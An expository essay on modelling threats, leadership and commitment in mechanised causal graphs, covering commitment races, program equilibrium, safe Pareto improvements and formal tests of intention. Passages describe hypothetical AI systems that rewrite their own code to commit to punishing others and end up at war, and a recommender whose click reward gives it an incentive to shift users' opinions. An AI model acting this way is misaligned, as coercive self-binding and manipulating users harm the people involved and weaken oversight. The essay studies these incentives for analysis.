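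The assumptions behind the discovery procedure prevent A from using this route. Agents play best responses, and for any fixed rule of B's, all of A's rules give A the same payoff. Agents also break ties the same way each time, so A picks the same rule whatever happens elsewhere in the game. The procedure identifies a decision by how its rule adapts, and A's rule never adapts, so the procedure labels D_A and U_A as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is accurate and the game derived from it is wrong. They leave open which agents learn to influence their payoffs through their decision rules, and how to extend the procedure to cover them.

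A small case with numbers shows what A is missing. A and B each pick 0 or 1, and neither sees the other's choice. B gets 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't. A gets 1 if B picks 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever A picks. If A picks 1 with probability p and B picks 1 with probability x, the expected payoffs are:

E[U_A] = x

E[U_B] = px + (1 − p)(1 − x)

A's payoff does not contain p, so every p is a best response to every x. B should pick 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. The game therefore has infinitely many Nash equilibria, with payoffs to A ranging from 0 to 1. If A breaks ties by picking 0, B also picks 0 and A gets nothing.

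A leader works out what x will be for each p. It picks p = 1, B matches it, and the leader gets 1. This is 1 more than the best responder gets, and the leader gives up nothing to get it. For this to work, B has to know A's rule but does not have to see A's act.

A best responder that happens to break ties by picking 1 would also get a payoff of 1. We can distinguish it from a leader by changing B's payoff so that B gets 1 for a mismatch. The leader then switches to picking 0, while the best responder keeps picking 1 and gets a payoff of 0. The leader adapts its rule when the rule's consequences change, which is how Kenton and colleagues informally describe an agent, so it is a mistake to call its decision a chance variable.

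### The leader's rationality relation

The two ways of choosing differ in what A holds fixed. A best responder's rule is any π that maximises

E[U_A | do(Π_A = π, Π_B = π_B)]

where π_B is the rule that B actually has. A leader's rule is any π that maximises

E[U_A | do(Π_A = π)]

where B remains free to respond to π according to its own rationality relation. For the leader, each candidate rule comes with its own reply from B.

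*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* does the same maximisation to find the best mixture for the leader in the Stackelberg game, but there the modeller does it and imposes the result on the leader from outside. Making the maximisation A's own rationality relation is a new step, though the published definitions come close to allowing it. Hammond and colleagues let a rationality relation describe almost any way of choosing, including acting at random or minimising one's own payoff. The later paper lets an intervention replace one relation with another that depends on different mechanisms, which could turn a best responder into a leader. The definitions fall short because a rationality relation takes as input the rule B has, whereas a leader needs to know which rule B would have in response to each rule A might choose.

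Leading also changes the mechanism edges. In the job market example, Hammond and colleagues remove the arrow from the firm's payoff to the worker's rule, because a worker who already knows the firm's rule doesn't also need to know what the firm wants. A leader does not take the other's rule as known, so it needs this information, and the arrow returns. For the same reason, the demand example gains an arrow from B's payoff to A's rule. If punishment reduced B's payoff by only 2 instead of 5, B would lose more by paying than by being punished, so a leader would give up the threat. A subgame-perfect A would not change its rule, because it never meant to punish B.

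With the original payoffs, a leader in the demand example adopts the threat, B pays, and A gets 3 instead of 0. But the leader's relation evaluates the rule as a whole, before play, and takes for granted that A will then follow it. How much this assumes depends on the game:

- In the matching game, once B has settled on 1, A has no reason to depart from its rule.
- In the demand example, A would want to depart from its rule only if B refused.
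- In the Stackelberg game, the leader would always do better by playing top once the follower has settled on right.

An agent can therefore be good at choosing rules for their effect on others and still fail as a leader because nothing holds it to its choice.

The definition must also handle ties, because when B is indifferent, E[U_A | do(Π_A = π)] has several possible values, one for each of B's best replies. A could assume the best of these, the worst, or some average. Assuming the worst can leave A with no best rule. In the Stackelberg game, for example, a leader that assumes the worst does better the closer it gets to the threshold of 2/3, as long as it doesn't reach it. Hammond and colleagues require a rationality relation to offer at least one rule in every situation, so this leader would have to accept any rule whose expected utility is within some small margin of the upper limit.

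### The mechanism behind B's mechanism

To lead, A must know how B selects its rules. In the published graphs, this is an assumption, not a variable. We can represent it as a variable by adding a node r_B, a mechanism for Π_B, which is itself the mechanism for B's act. The new node has an arrow to Π_B and, if A is a leader, another to Π_A.

The extra node affects how an experiment could detect leaders. Kenton and colleagues test each arrow while holding every other mechanism fixed, including Π_B. But a leader that knows B's rule is fixed has no reason to try to change it, so in this test it behaves like an indifferent best responder. To repair the procedure, the experimenter would have to drop the assumption about best responses and also leave B free to respond, change what A wants from B, and see whether A's rule changes.

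Once r_B is a variable, B may have a reason to change it. In the demand example, a B that best responds to A's rule pays and gets −3. If B instead selects rules by refusing whatever A's rule is, and A knows this, then no threat can make B pay. A leader therefore makes no threat, and both get 0, which leaves B 3 better off than if it responded to threats. But A can likewise select rules by threatening B no matter what B is like. If B knows this and adapts, it pays, because losing 3 is better than losing 5. The payoffs are again (3, −3), and B now has a reason to move up another level.

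Diffractor (2021), in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, describes this ladder in terms of functions. At the bottom, a player picks an action. One level up, the player reacts to the other's action, and above that it picks an action that exploits how the other reacts. At the next level, it chooses a way of reacting that gives the other player an incentive, as a threat does. One level higher, it refuses to respond to such incentives. The functions determine a pair of actions if one player is exactly one level above the other, but not if both are at the same level. Two identical players who each try to find the other's level and go one higher will loop forever. With three players, having one player a level above the others is not enough, because once that player has settled on a strategy, the other two are still at the same level as each other.

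Two proposals would let players at the same level play each other. Diffractor describes a colleague's older idea, in which each pair of strategies generates a random process over pairs of strategies one level down. The players sample from the long-run behaviour of this process, and repeat until they reach actions. Little is known about the outcomes this produces. Nisan (2021), in *My take on higher-order game theory*, instead looks for mutually consistent beliefs. Two players who both best respond to accurate beliefs about each other's actions reach a Nash equilibrium, and players at higher levels would need consistent beliefs about each other's ways of responding. Nisan suggests that the levels end at infinity, where another level adds nothing new, but had not worked out the mathematics.

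Game theorists already deal with one endless hierarchy, that of players' beliefs about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains that a player needs beliefs about the other players' choices and information, and that this information includes the other players' beliefs. Since John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s, theorists have represented the whole hierarchy with a single variable, the player's type. This works because the higher levels only describe the players in more detail. In the demand example, however, each new level adds a choice that can reverse the outcome.

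The graph needs only as many levels as there are processes that adapt to one another. If B refuses all demands because of a law that parliament passed without considering people like A, r_B is a fixed fact, and one extra node is enough. If parliament passed the law to deter people like A, the legislative process belongs in the graph too. The same problem of where to draw the boundary arose with the thermostat and its designers.

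### When both agents lead

So far only one agent at a time has been a leader at the level of decision rules. The game of Chicken shows what can happen when both are. Two drivers head towards each other, and each swerves or goes straight. The payoffs to A and B are:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability s, swerving has an expected payoff of −s and going straight has one of 1 − 11s, so swerving is better if s is above 0.1. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each goes straight 10 per cent of the time, they crash 1 per cent of the time, and each gets −0.1 on average.

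If A is the only leader, A commits to going straight, B swerves, and A gets 1. If both are leaders, each compares its options assuming the other is free to respond, so both commit to going straight and get −10. A was relying on the edge from Π_A to Π_B, but B's commitment cuts the edges into Π_B, just as A's commitment cuts the edges into Π_A.

The crash satisfies both leaders' rationality relations, since each chose the best rule against a driver who would respond, but both were wrong about the other driver. Correcting this mistake leads to another. If each driver realises that the other will go straight regardless, each should swerve, and then both predictions are wrong again. The demand example has the same problem. If A commits to punishing refusals while B commits to refusing, the payoffs are (−1, −5), which is worse for both than if neither had committed.

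Suppose that each driver first decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to commit to going straight or to wait. A driver who waits sees whether the other has committed and swerves if so. If both wait, they play the equilibrium worth −0.1 to each. This earlier decision is itself a game of Chicken, because committing yields 1 against a driver who waits and −10 against one who also commits.

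In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits with a probability of about 10.9 per cent. The option to commit makes both drivers worse off, since they crash about 2 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, and each gets a payoff of about −0.2 instead of −0.1. The risk that the other driver has committed deters each from committing, which is worthwhile only if that risk is below about 10.9 per cent.

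### Rival commitments and races

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede, provided the other side finds out. If both sides can do this, they may bind themselves to incompatible positions and reach a stalemate.

Schelling also described ways out that depend on the details of real bargaining. A party that cannot receive a threat has no reason to give in to it, so being hard to reach can be an advantage. In a mechanised graph, the threatener's intervention is then hidden. A bargainer can also make the terms of the other side's commitment so unclear that nobody can be sure whether a concession would break it. These remedies work only if one side commits or communicates before the other, or if commitments are loose enough to reinterpret, so they do not help two drivers who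 throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that because leading is an advantage, agents have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought things through. The argument is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such agents are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. If two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

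An agent commits "first" if the other has learned of its commitment before choosing. An agent that can predict another's commitment in detail may therefore be the one that gives way, even if it moves earlier. This gives agents a reason to avoid learning about others before committing, as well as a reason to hurry.

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two well-meaning AI systems each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different standard for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each considers the other's idea of a reasonable request to be bullying, and their commitments lock them into war.

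One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents also have an incentive to rush their thinking, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself simply by altering its code, that others might believe its commitments more readily, and that it may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

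Both replies have some merit, but the race depends heavily on what agents expect of each other. In the calculation above, committing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side has also committed is below about 11 per cent. Agents that believed Kokotajlo's argument and applied it to each other would have a strong reason to wait. The danger is greatest when agents wrongly expect to meet mostly followers. Kokotajlo says he holds the claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

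A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that a superintelligent system could escape this kind of influence by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly, the proposal keeps that conflict from becoming a disaster. In Chicken, refusing to look before committing protects a driver from the other's threats but does not prevent a crash.

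### Commitments that depend on the other's commitment

The crash happens because each driver commits to an act regardless of what the other has committed to. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied commitments that can depend on the other player's commitment. Each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

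The same idea works in Chicken with the program "swerve if the other program is a copy of this one, and otherwise go straight". Two copies both swerve, and each driver gets 0. A driver who submits a different program faces an opponent that goes straight, and can get at most −1.

In a mechanised graph, the programs take the place of r_A and r_B, and each program is a node with arrows to both decision rules because each program reads the other. Neither player has to lead in choosing a program, since it is enough for each program to be a best response to the other. The programs only compare texts, so neither has to predict what the other thinks it will do.

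Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet gave a more general treatment in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). A promise such as "I will do whatever you commit to do" has no definite meaning if the other side promises the same. The paper avoids this circularity by giving each player a set of commitment devices, each of which specifies what to do against every device the other player could use. Players can also decline to commit and play the game as usual. The paper proves that in two-player games, conditional commitments can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Tennenholtz has a similar result for programs.

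This generality is also the approach's main weakness. In Chicken, a driver can always secure −1 by swerving. Conditional commitments can therefore support 0 for each driver, but also 1 for one driver and −1 for the other. In the demand example, they support both the outcome in which B refuses and A leaves B alone and the one in which A's threat succeeds. The theorems show that the players can avoid a crash, but not which safe outcome they will choose, even though that choice is the source of their conflict.

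Comparing texts is also fragile. Suppose both drivers submit programs that swerve only for an exact copy, but one driver adds a blank line. The programs no longer match, so both drivers go straight and get −10. Kokotajlo's two AI systems fail in much the same way, because each has a peaceful policy but tolerates only its own version of fairness.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) reduces this problem for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. The small probability ensures that two such programs eventually stop simulating each other, and they cooperate even if their texts differ.

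Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé accept that players may fail to agree and try to limit the damage. Their paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) adds a renegotiation step to the players' programs. If the programs' default choices would conflict, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate and gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no player can do better without another doing worse. In this version of Chicken, that raises the worst-case payoff from −10 to −1.

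The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda for work on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. Renegotiation leaves each player free to bargain hard, so they don't have to agree in advance on what is fair. But the programs must be able to read each other and to change what they do after discovering the conflict, so renegotiation is not open to a player who has made an irreversible commitment, such as a driver without a steering wheel.

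## Where to put the act that delivers the threat

The calculations so far took A's rule as given, without showing how A came to have it or how B learned of it. Making a threat usually requires an act, such as sending a letter or building something. Suppose A can install a device that punishes B if B refuses and does nothing if B pays. A cannot switch it off. Installing it lowers A's payoff by 0.5, and punishment lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 5, as before. B refuses if there is no device and pays if there is one, but the definition of a mechanised graph does not allow an arrow from the installation to B's decision rule.

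### Why an act has no arrow to a rule

Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between object-level variables, arrows between mechanisms, and one arrow from each mechanism to its own object-level variable. Neither their definition nor the stricter one in Hammond and colleagues allows an arrow from an event to a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues note that Mr Jones cannot adapt his watering habits to a change someone makes to the grass after those habits are in place.

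The discovery procedure enforces the ban. If B's rule depends on whether the device is installed, the experimenter records an arrow from the installation to Π_B. The procedure then sorts all the arrows into the permitted kinds. This arrow fits none of them, so the procedure stops before looking for agents and returns an error that the graph is not a mechanised causal model.

The ban follows from the order of a mechanised graph, in which the mechanisms are settled first and the events then follow from them. If the installation could change B's rule, the rule would have one value before the installation and another afterwards, and the single node Π_B cannot hold both. The error is therefore a sign that one node is standing for two things. The modeller can repair the graph in three ways, each of which applies the published definitions to a case that the papers do not discuss.

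### The device as something B sees

The simplest fix is to let B observe the device. Installing it becomes A's decision D_I, with an arrow to B's decision D_B. B's decision rule must then specify what B does if it sees a device and what it does if it sees none.

The graph also needs a variable P for whether punishment happens. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. If the graph had only the installation and A's rule for punishing, installing the device would rule out the rule "never punish". With P in the graph, A still makes a decision D_A after seeing what B did, but that decision determines P only if there is no device. If there is one, P depends on whether B refused. Kenton and colleagues use a similar structure for an AI system whose actions a human can override.

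Subgame perfection is enough to solve this game. Without the device, B refuses and both get 0, as before. With it, B pays and A gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so A installs it. A does not have to be a leader, because B can see the device and the device removes A's chance to back down.

B's rule is "pay if there is a device, otherwise refuse" whether or not A installs one. Installing the device changes what B sees, so the same rule produces a different decision. This effect runs along the object-level arrow from D_I to D_B. There is no mechanism edge from A's rule for installing to B's rule, because B sees whether there is a device and doesn't need to know how likely A was to install it. B's rule does depend on how the device works, since B would refuse if the device punished payers instead of refusers.

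If B cannot see the device, knowing A's rule for installing it would help B estimate the risk, so an edge appears from that rule to B's rule. Hiding information has the opposite effect in the job market example, where, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* notes, hiding the degree from the firm removes the edge from the worker's rule to the firm's. A hidden device is also worthless to A, because it lowers A's payoff by 0.5 and may lead to a further loss of 1, and B cannot respond to it. A therefore does not install it, and B refuses.

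This model shows who acted, what the act cost and what B saw. It can also represent a letter that might get lost, with an extra variable for whether it arrives. But it doesn't show a change in B's rule, because it assumes B has a response to the device before A installs it.

### The device as an earlier stage

The situation can instead be split into two games. In the first, A decides whether to install the device. The second is the original demand, and its mechanisms depend on the outcome of the first. If A installs the device, A's rule in the second game is fixed at "punish if and only if refused". Otherwise, A chooses as usual. B chooses a rule for the second game after the first is over. Solving the second game for each outcome again gives A 2.5 with the device and 0 without it. But B's rule is now a single choice between paying and refusing, and installing the device changes it from "refuse"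 to "pay".

If the two games are drawn as one graph, it contains an arrow from an event to a later rule. Kenton and colleagues draw such arrows in an appendix, as a step in deriving a mechanised graph. Their example is a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its policy in round 2 depends on its choice and reward in round 1, so arrows run from that choice and reward to the round 2 policy.

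They then remove the round-1 events from the graph. The round-1 reward mechanism, which used to affect the policy through the reward, now has a direct edge to the policy. Finally, they merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Observing a merged node means observing its value in round 2, while intervening on it means setting it in both rounds. The discovery procedure would reject the original graph, but it accepts the final one.

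The same steps can produce the edge from A's rule to B's rule in the demand example. Suppose B refuses in round 1, A punishes, and B's rule in round 2 takes this into account. Removing the events of round 1 leaves an edge from A's rule to B's. The edge summarises everything A did that taught B what to expect, but the graph no longer shows the letters, devices and punishments themselves. After the merger, an intervention sets A's rule for both rounds, so the graph also cannot represent an A that punishes in round 1 and stops in round 2.

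Keeping the stages separate avoids this loss, but the modeller must assume that B reconsiders its rule between them. A company with a standing policy of never paying might not reconsider it for years. The modeller therefore needs to know how fast B adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring this by extending the framework with mechanism interventions at different timescales.

### The device as an outside intervention

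The modeller can also leave the installation out of the graph and fix A's rule from outside, as in the earlier calculations. Hammond and colleagues describe a visible intervention as producing a slightly different game, which the agents then knowingly play. Saying that B's rule changed then means that it differs between the two games.

This placement shows most clearly how A's rule affects B's, and it makes visible and hidden commitments easy to compare. But no agent in the model decides to install the device, so the model omits the device's cost unless the modeller also changes A's payoff, and it gives no reason for A to install it.

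The omission matters when the device is secret. If the device is modelled as an outside intervention, the result is a refusal followed by punishment, with payoffs of (−1, −5), but the model does not show whether A would install it. If installing it is modelled as A's own decision, A never does so.

### Whether B's rule really changed

B's rule stays the same if B observes the device, but changes if the installation is modelled as an earlier stage or an outside intervention. B does the same thing in all these models.

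A sceptic can extend this to anything that makes B behave differently. A letter, a persuasive book or ten years of bad experiences can each be treated as one more input to a fixed rule. In the extreme case, the input is B's entire history and the rule is the function from that history to B's next action, so no experience could change the rule.

Work on reinforcement learning makes this precise. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from a chosen set of basic behaviours and interprets every agent as if it were searching through that set. The search follows a learning rule, which *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes as a function that selects a basic behaviour for each history. An agent that seems to change its behaviour is therefore following one fixed function of its history. Conversely, the single rule "Pay if there is a device, otherwise refuse" can also be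 described as switching between the rules "always pay" and "always refuse".

If the sceptic is right, "A changed B's decision rule" describes which inputs the modeller gave B's rule, not anything that happened between A and B. That would undermine the main reason for using mechanised graphs to represent threats.

The formalism requires object-level variables and mechanism variables but has no test for which set a variable belongs to, so the modeller chooses. Researchers have chosen differently. In a 2021 paper on agents whose actions a human can override, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt drew the decision rule as an ordinary node, which Kenton and colleagues say led to some confusion. The ban on arrows from events to rules also fits poorly with agents that can reflect. One letter may lead a person to change their whole approach to demands, and the sender may be relying on that change.

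Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice, such as which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A policy that responds to its inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if one regards the policy as a fixed function. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave it to later work to define these frames formally and determine which are defensible.

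Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. They argue that these results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism differs between graphs. It is the way a blueprint becomes a thermometer if the blueprint is in the graph, and otherwise the distribution of thermometers that get built.

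The same is true of B's rule. Suppose A installs the device in 30 per cent of encounters, chosen at random. If the graph includes the device, B's rule is "pay if there is a device, otherwise refuse", and it stays the same when A doubles the rate of installation. If the graph leaves out the device, B's rule is "pay 30 per cent of the time", and doubling the rate changes it to "pay 60 per cent of the time". Both descriptions are correct, because "B's rule" refers to a different variable in each graph.

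When a modeller tries to identify the source of an action in a causal model, the choice of variables determines the question, but experiments then determine the answer, and the modeller can get it wrong. Abel and colleagues go too far in citing this work for the claim that identifying the source rests entirely on the choice of variables.

This is also the best reply to the sceptic. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and set every variable, including every mechanism, and their account of repeated play provides one. A and B can repeat the demand without a device until their habits settle, then play one round with a device in B's view. If B pays in that round, B's rule already covered the device, so the device belongs in the graph as something B observes. If B refuses at first and starts paying only after many rounds with the device, B's rule has changed.

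The sceptic can still say that B was following the fixed rule "refuse until the device has been there for ten rounds". But that rule covers whole sequences of rounds, so it is a different variable, and measuring it would require restarting B and watching many sequences.

Repeated play works better for habits and trained systems than for a thoughtful person who receives one letter and may have no settled response to compare with. Even for that person, a threat differs from the bank clerk's mistake in one way that doesn't depend on how we describe B's rule. Under the threat, B pays because of what the device does, and would refuse if it punished payers instead. B loses money through the clerk's mistake whatever the consequences of paying, because B's rule plays no part in it.

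### A route that the ordinary graph hides

A mechanism edge can also summarise a long series of events that would be impractical to draw one by one, as in the content recommender example described earlier. Carey, Langlois and colleagues analysed an early version of that example with ordinary influence diagrams in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020).

In the original design, the system's reward is the number of clicks, which depends on the user's opinions after seeing the recommendations. The diagram has an arrow from the recommendation to the user's later opinions and another from those opinions to the reward. Under the graphical test, a system can have an incentive to control a variable if a directed path leads from its decision through that variable to its reward, so this system can have an incentive to change the user's opinions. The redesign rewards clicks predicted from the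 user's original opinions, so the diagram no longer has a path from the later opinions to the reward and no longer shows an incentive to change them.

Carey and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions, a condition the arrows do not show. They suggest using a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained by showing each user only one post.

Suppose past users who saw angry posts became angrier and clicked more. A model trained on their behaviour predicts 5 clicks after an angry post and 4 after a calm one, so the system recommends the angry post. If angry posts instead put people off, the retrained model might predict 3 clicks after one, and the system would switch to calm posts. Writing H for the user's later opinion, U for the reward and D for the recommendation, the route from the way opinions change to the system's rule is:

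Θ_H → Θ_U → Π_D

Kenton and colleagues' definition allows the first edge but Hammond and colleagues' does not, because the mechanism of a reward is not a decision rule. The first edge summarises many earlier events in which users saw posts, changed their minds and clicked, and engineers then fitted a model to the clicks.

A threat can work through the same kind of route. If B relies on software that estimates risks from past incidents, A's history of punishing refusals can make B pay without B observing A. The edges would run from A's rule to the software's mechanism and from there to B's rule.

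### Choosing a model

The choice depends mainly on what varies between encounters and what the modeller wants to explain. If only some encounters have a device and B can tell which, the device should be a variable that B observes. Leaving it out can be badly misleading. If A installs the device in 30 per cent of encounters, B pays in those and refuses in the rest, and no punishment happens. A modeller who left out the device would conclude that A never punishes and that B gives away 3 for nothing in 30 per cent of encounters.

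A two-stage model is better if the act happens once and leads B to rethink how to handle many later demands, or if B needs time to adapt. The modeller should then specify when B can revise its rule and include anything B can do in the first stage, such as refusing to open A's letters.

Modelling a commitment as an outside intervention is enough to work out what that commitment would do, or to compare it with others. It is the wrong model for explaining why A made a threat, because it leaves out A's decision to threaten.

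In every case, it helps to write down how one would measure and set each variable, and whether a change applies to one encounter or all. It also helps to check a conclusion in more than one model. B pays because of the device in all three models, but whether A changed B's rule depends on the model, so anyone who says that A did should specify what B's rule already took into account.

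## Testing whether changing the other's rule was the reason for acting

A's conduct can change B's rule even if A did not act in order to change it. Suppose A has a violent temper and punishes refusals out of anger, with no thought for how B will respond. B finds out and starts paying. A's rule affects B's rule just as a calculated threat would, but that effect is not A's reason for having the rule. To tell the two cases apart, we need to define what an agent acts for.

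Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems describes the attempt to find a definition as the road to hell. The most useful proposal here uses causal graphs.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

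In the main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Say the insurance pays 10 and losing the garage costs Bob 2, so the fire is worth 8 to him and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and Bob would not light the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, and Bob would still light the fire. Destroying the car is therefore a side effect, even if Bob knew it would happen. Some legal definitions count near-certain side effects as indirectly intended, but this definition does not.

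The full definition compares the agent's policy π with a reference set of other policies it could have followed. It also refers to settings. A setting is one way in which all the chance events could turn out, so a policy and a setting together determine every variable. An agent intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to a set Y of outcomes. Each outcome in Y comes with a set of settings, and e is among the settings for O.
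2. Some policy π′ in the reference set would be at least as good for the agent as π, if we fixed the outcomes in Y, in their settings, at the values they have under π.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfies condition 2.

Condition 2 does most of the work. With U for the agent's total payoff, it is the inequality

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π]

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the reason for using sets of outcomes. In its example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Ignoring the risk of prison, each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb, because he would get 100 by planting it and only 50 otherwise. The same is true of Sibella. A test that guaranteed one death at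 a time would therefore imply that Louis intends neither. If both deaths are guaranteed, he no longer needs the bomb, so he intends both.

Condition 3 is needed because the set could otherwise include outcomes that had no bearing on the decision. Suppose instead that Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Guaranteeing both deaths would still remove his reason to plant the bomb, but guaranteeing Rufus's death alone would too. The set containing both deaths is therefore not minimal, and Sibella's death counts as a side effect.

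### What the definition corrects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. They first identify the variables that the agent intends to affect, using guarantees and minimal sets as above. They then say that the agent intends the values of those variables that are best for it, among the values it considers possible. Ward and colleagues keep the idea of the first step but object to the second.

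One counterexample to the older definition of intention is a recommender system that gets a reward when a user watches. It chooses what to show, and some content keeps the user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest reward, but the system cannot affect whether this happens. Under the older definition, the system intends the watching that happens during sleep, because that is the best possible outcome. It does not intend the ordinary watching, even though that is the reason for its choice of content.

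Specifying the settings solves both problems. In the settings where the user falls asleep, the outcome is the same under every policy, so fixing it makes no difference and condition 3 excludes those settings. Similarly, in the demand example, if a bank clerk sometimes debits B's account by mistake, A does not intend those payments but can still intend the ones B makes because of the threat.

Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence. If A is convinced that B will refuse whatever happens, A may punish B, but not with the intention of making B pay.

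### Which outcomes an agent can intend

Ward and colleagues also prove a graphical criterion. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. In Bob's case, such a path runs through the insurance payment. An arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car, but no path leads from the car to Bob's utility.

The criterion is complete in the sense that, for any graph with such a path, some choice of numbers makes the outcome intended. Finding such a path does not show that the outcome is intended in a particular case, but the absence of one rules out intention.

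This is the path test that revealed the content recommender's incentive to change users' opinions. It belongs to an older concept, the instrumental control incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced this concept to identify the variables that an agent could use to raise its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an incentive to control X if the first copy affects its utility. The formal definition requires this to hold under every optimal policy.

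An instrumental control incentive is a property of a situation and depends on what would matter to an agent acting optimally there. An intention concerns a particular agent's reasons for choosing its policy, which need not be optimal.

### Applying the test to the demand

Ward and colleagues define intention for one agent making one decision, so we have to recast the demand example before using their definition. The object-level graph has no path from A's act to B's payment, so under that definition A could never punish with the intention of getting B to pay.

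We can instead treat the choice of Π_A as A's only decision, and Π_B as an ordinary variable that responds to it by best reply, which is how a leader sees the game. The graph then contains the path

Π_A → Π_B → D_B → U_A

A's rule, "punish if and only if refused", gives A a payoff of 3, while the alternative, never punishing, gives 0. If we fix Π_B at "pay", never punishing also gives 3, so it is as good as A's rule and condition 2 holds. If we fix nothing, never punishing still gives 0, so no smaller set satisfies the condition. A therefore intends B's rule to be "pay".

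The test gives sensible results for other outcomes too. B loses 3 by paying, but holding that loss fixed does not help A, so it is a side effect like the damage to Alice's car. When the threat succeeds, A leaves B alone. Holding that act fixed does not help A either, because B would still refuse to pay someone who never punishes.

The test also separates a leader from an agent that just happens to have a threatening rule. In the plain best-response equilibrium where B pays, A takes B's rule as given, so it expects that never punishing would also get it 3. Because this alternative is already as good as A's actual policy before we guarantee anything, the minimal set is empty and A intends nothing by the rule.

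### The payment is intended too

However, we cannot tell from the definition whether A wanted to change B's rule or only to get this one payment. If we fix D_B at "pay" and let B's rule respond as usual, A gets 3 by never punishing, so A intends the payment as well as the rule. The definition deliberately includes the steps by which an agent reaches its goal, and here B's rule is A's means of getting the payment. Similarly, in one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans.

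We can distinguish the two aims when B's rule affects more than one payment. Suppose the same rule will govern a second, identical demand, so that the threat is worth 6 to A. If we guarantee only the first payment, B will refuse the second demand, so never punishing gives A only 3 and A still has a reason to make the threat. If we guarantee the rule, never punishing gives A 6, and A no longer has that reason. Guaranteeing only the first payment therefore tests whether A wanted anything more than that payment.

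Minimality can produce odd answers when an agent values both the means and the end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. Guaranteeing the grades would be enough to stop the student from studying, because the job would follow. Guaranteeing only the job would not be enough, because the student also wants the grades. The only minimal set therefore contains the grades alone, which implies that the student does not intend to get the job.

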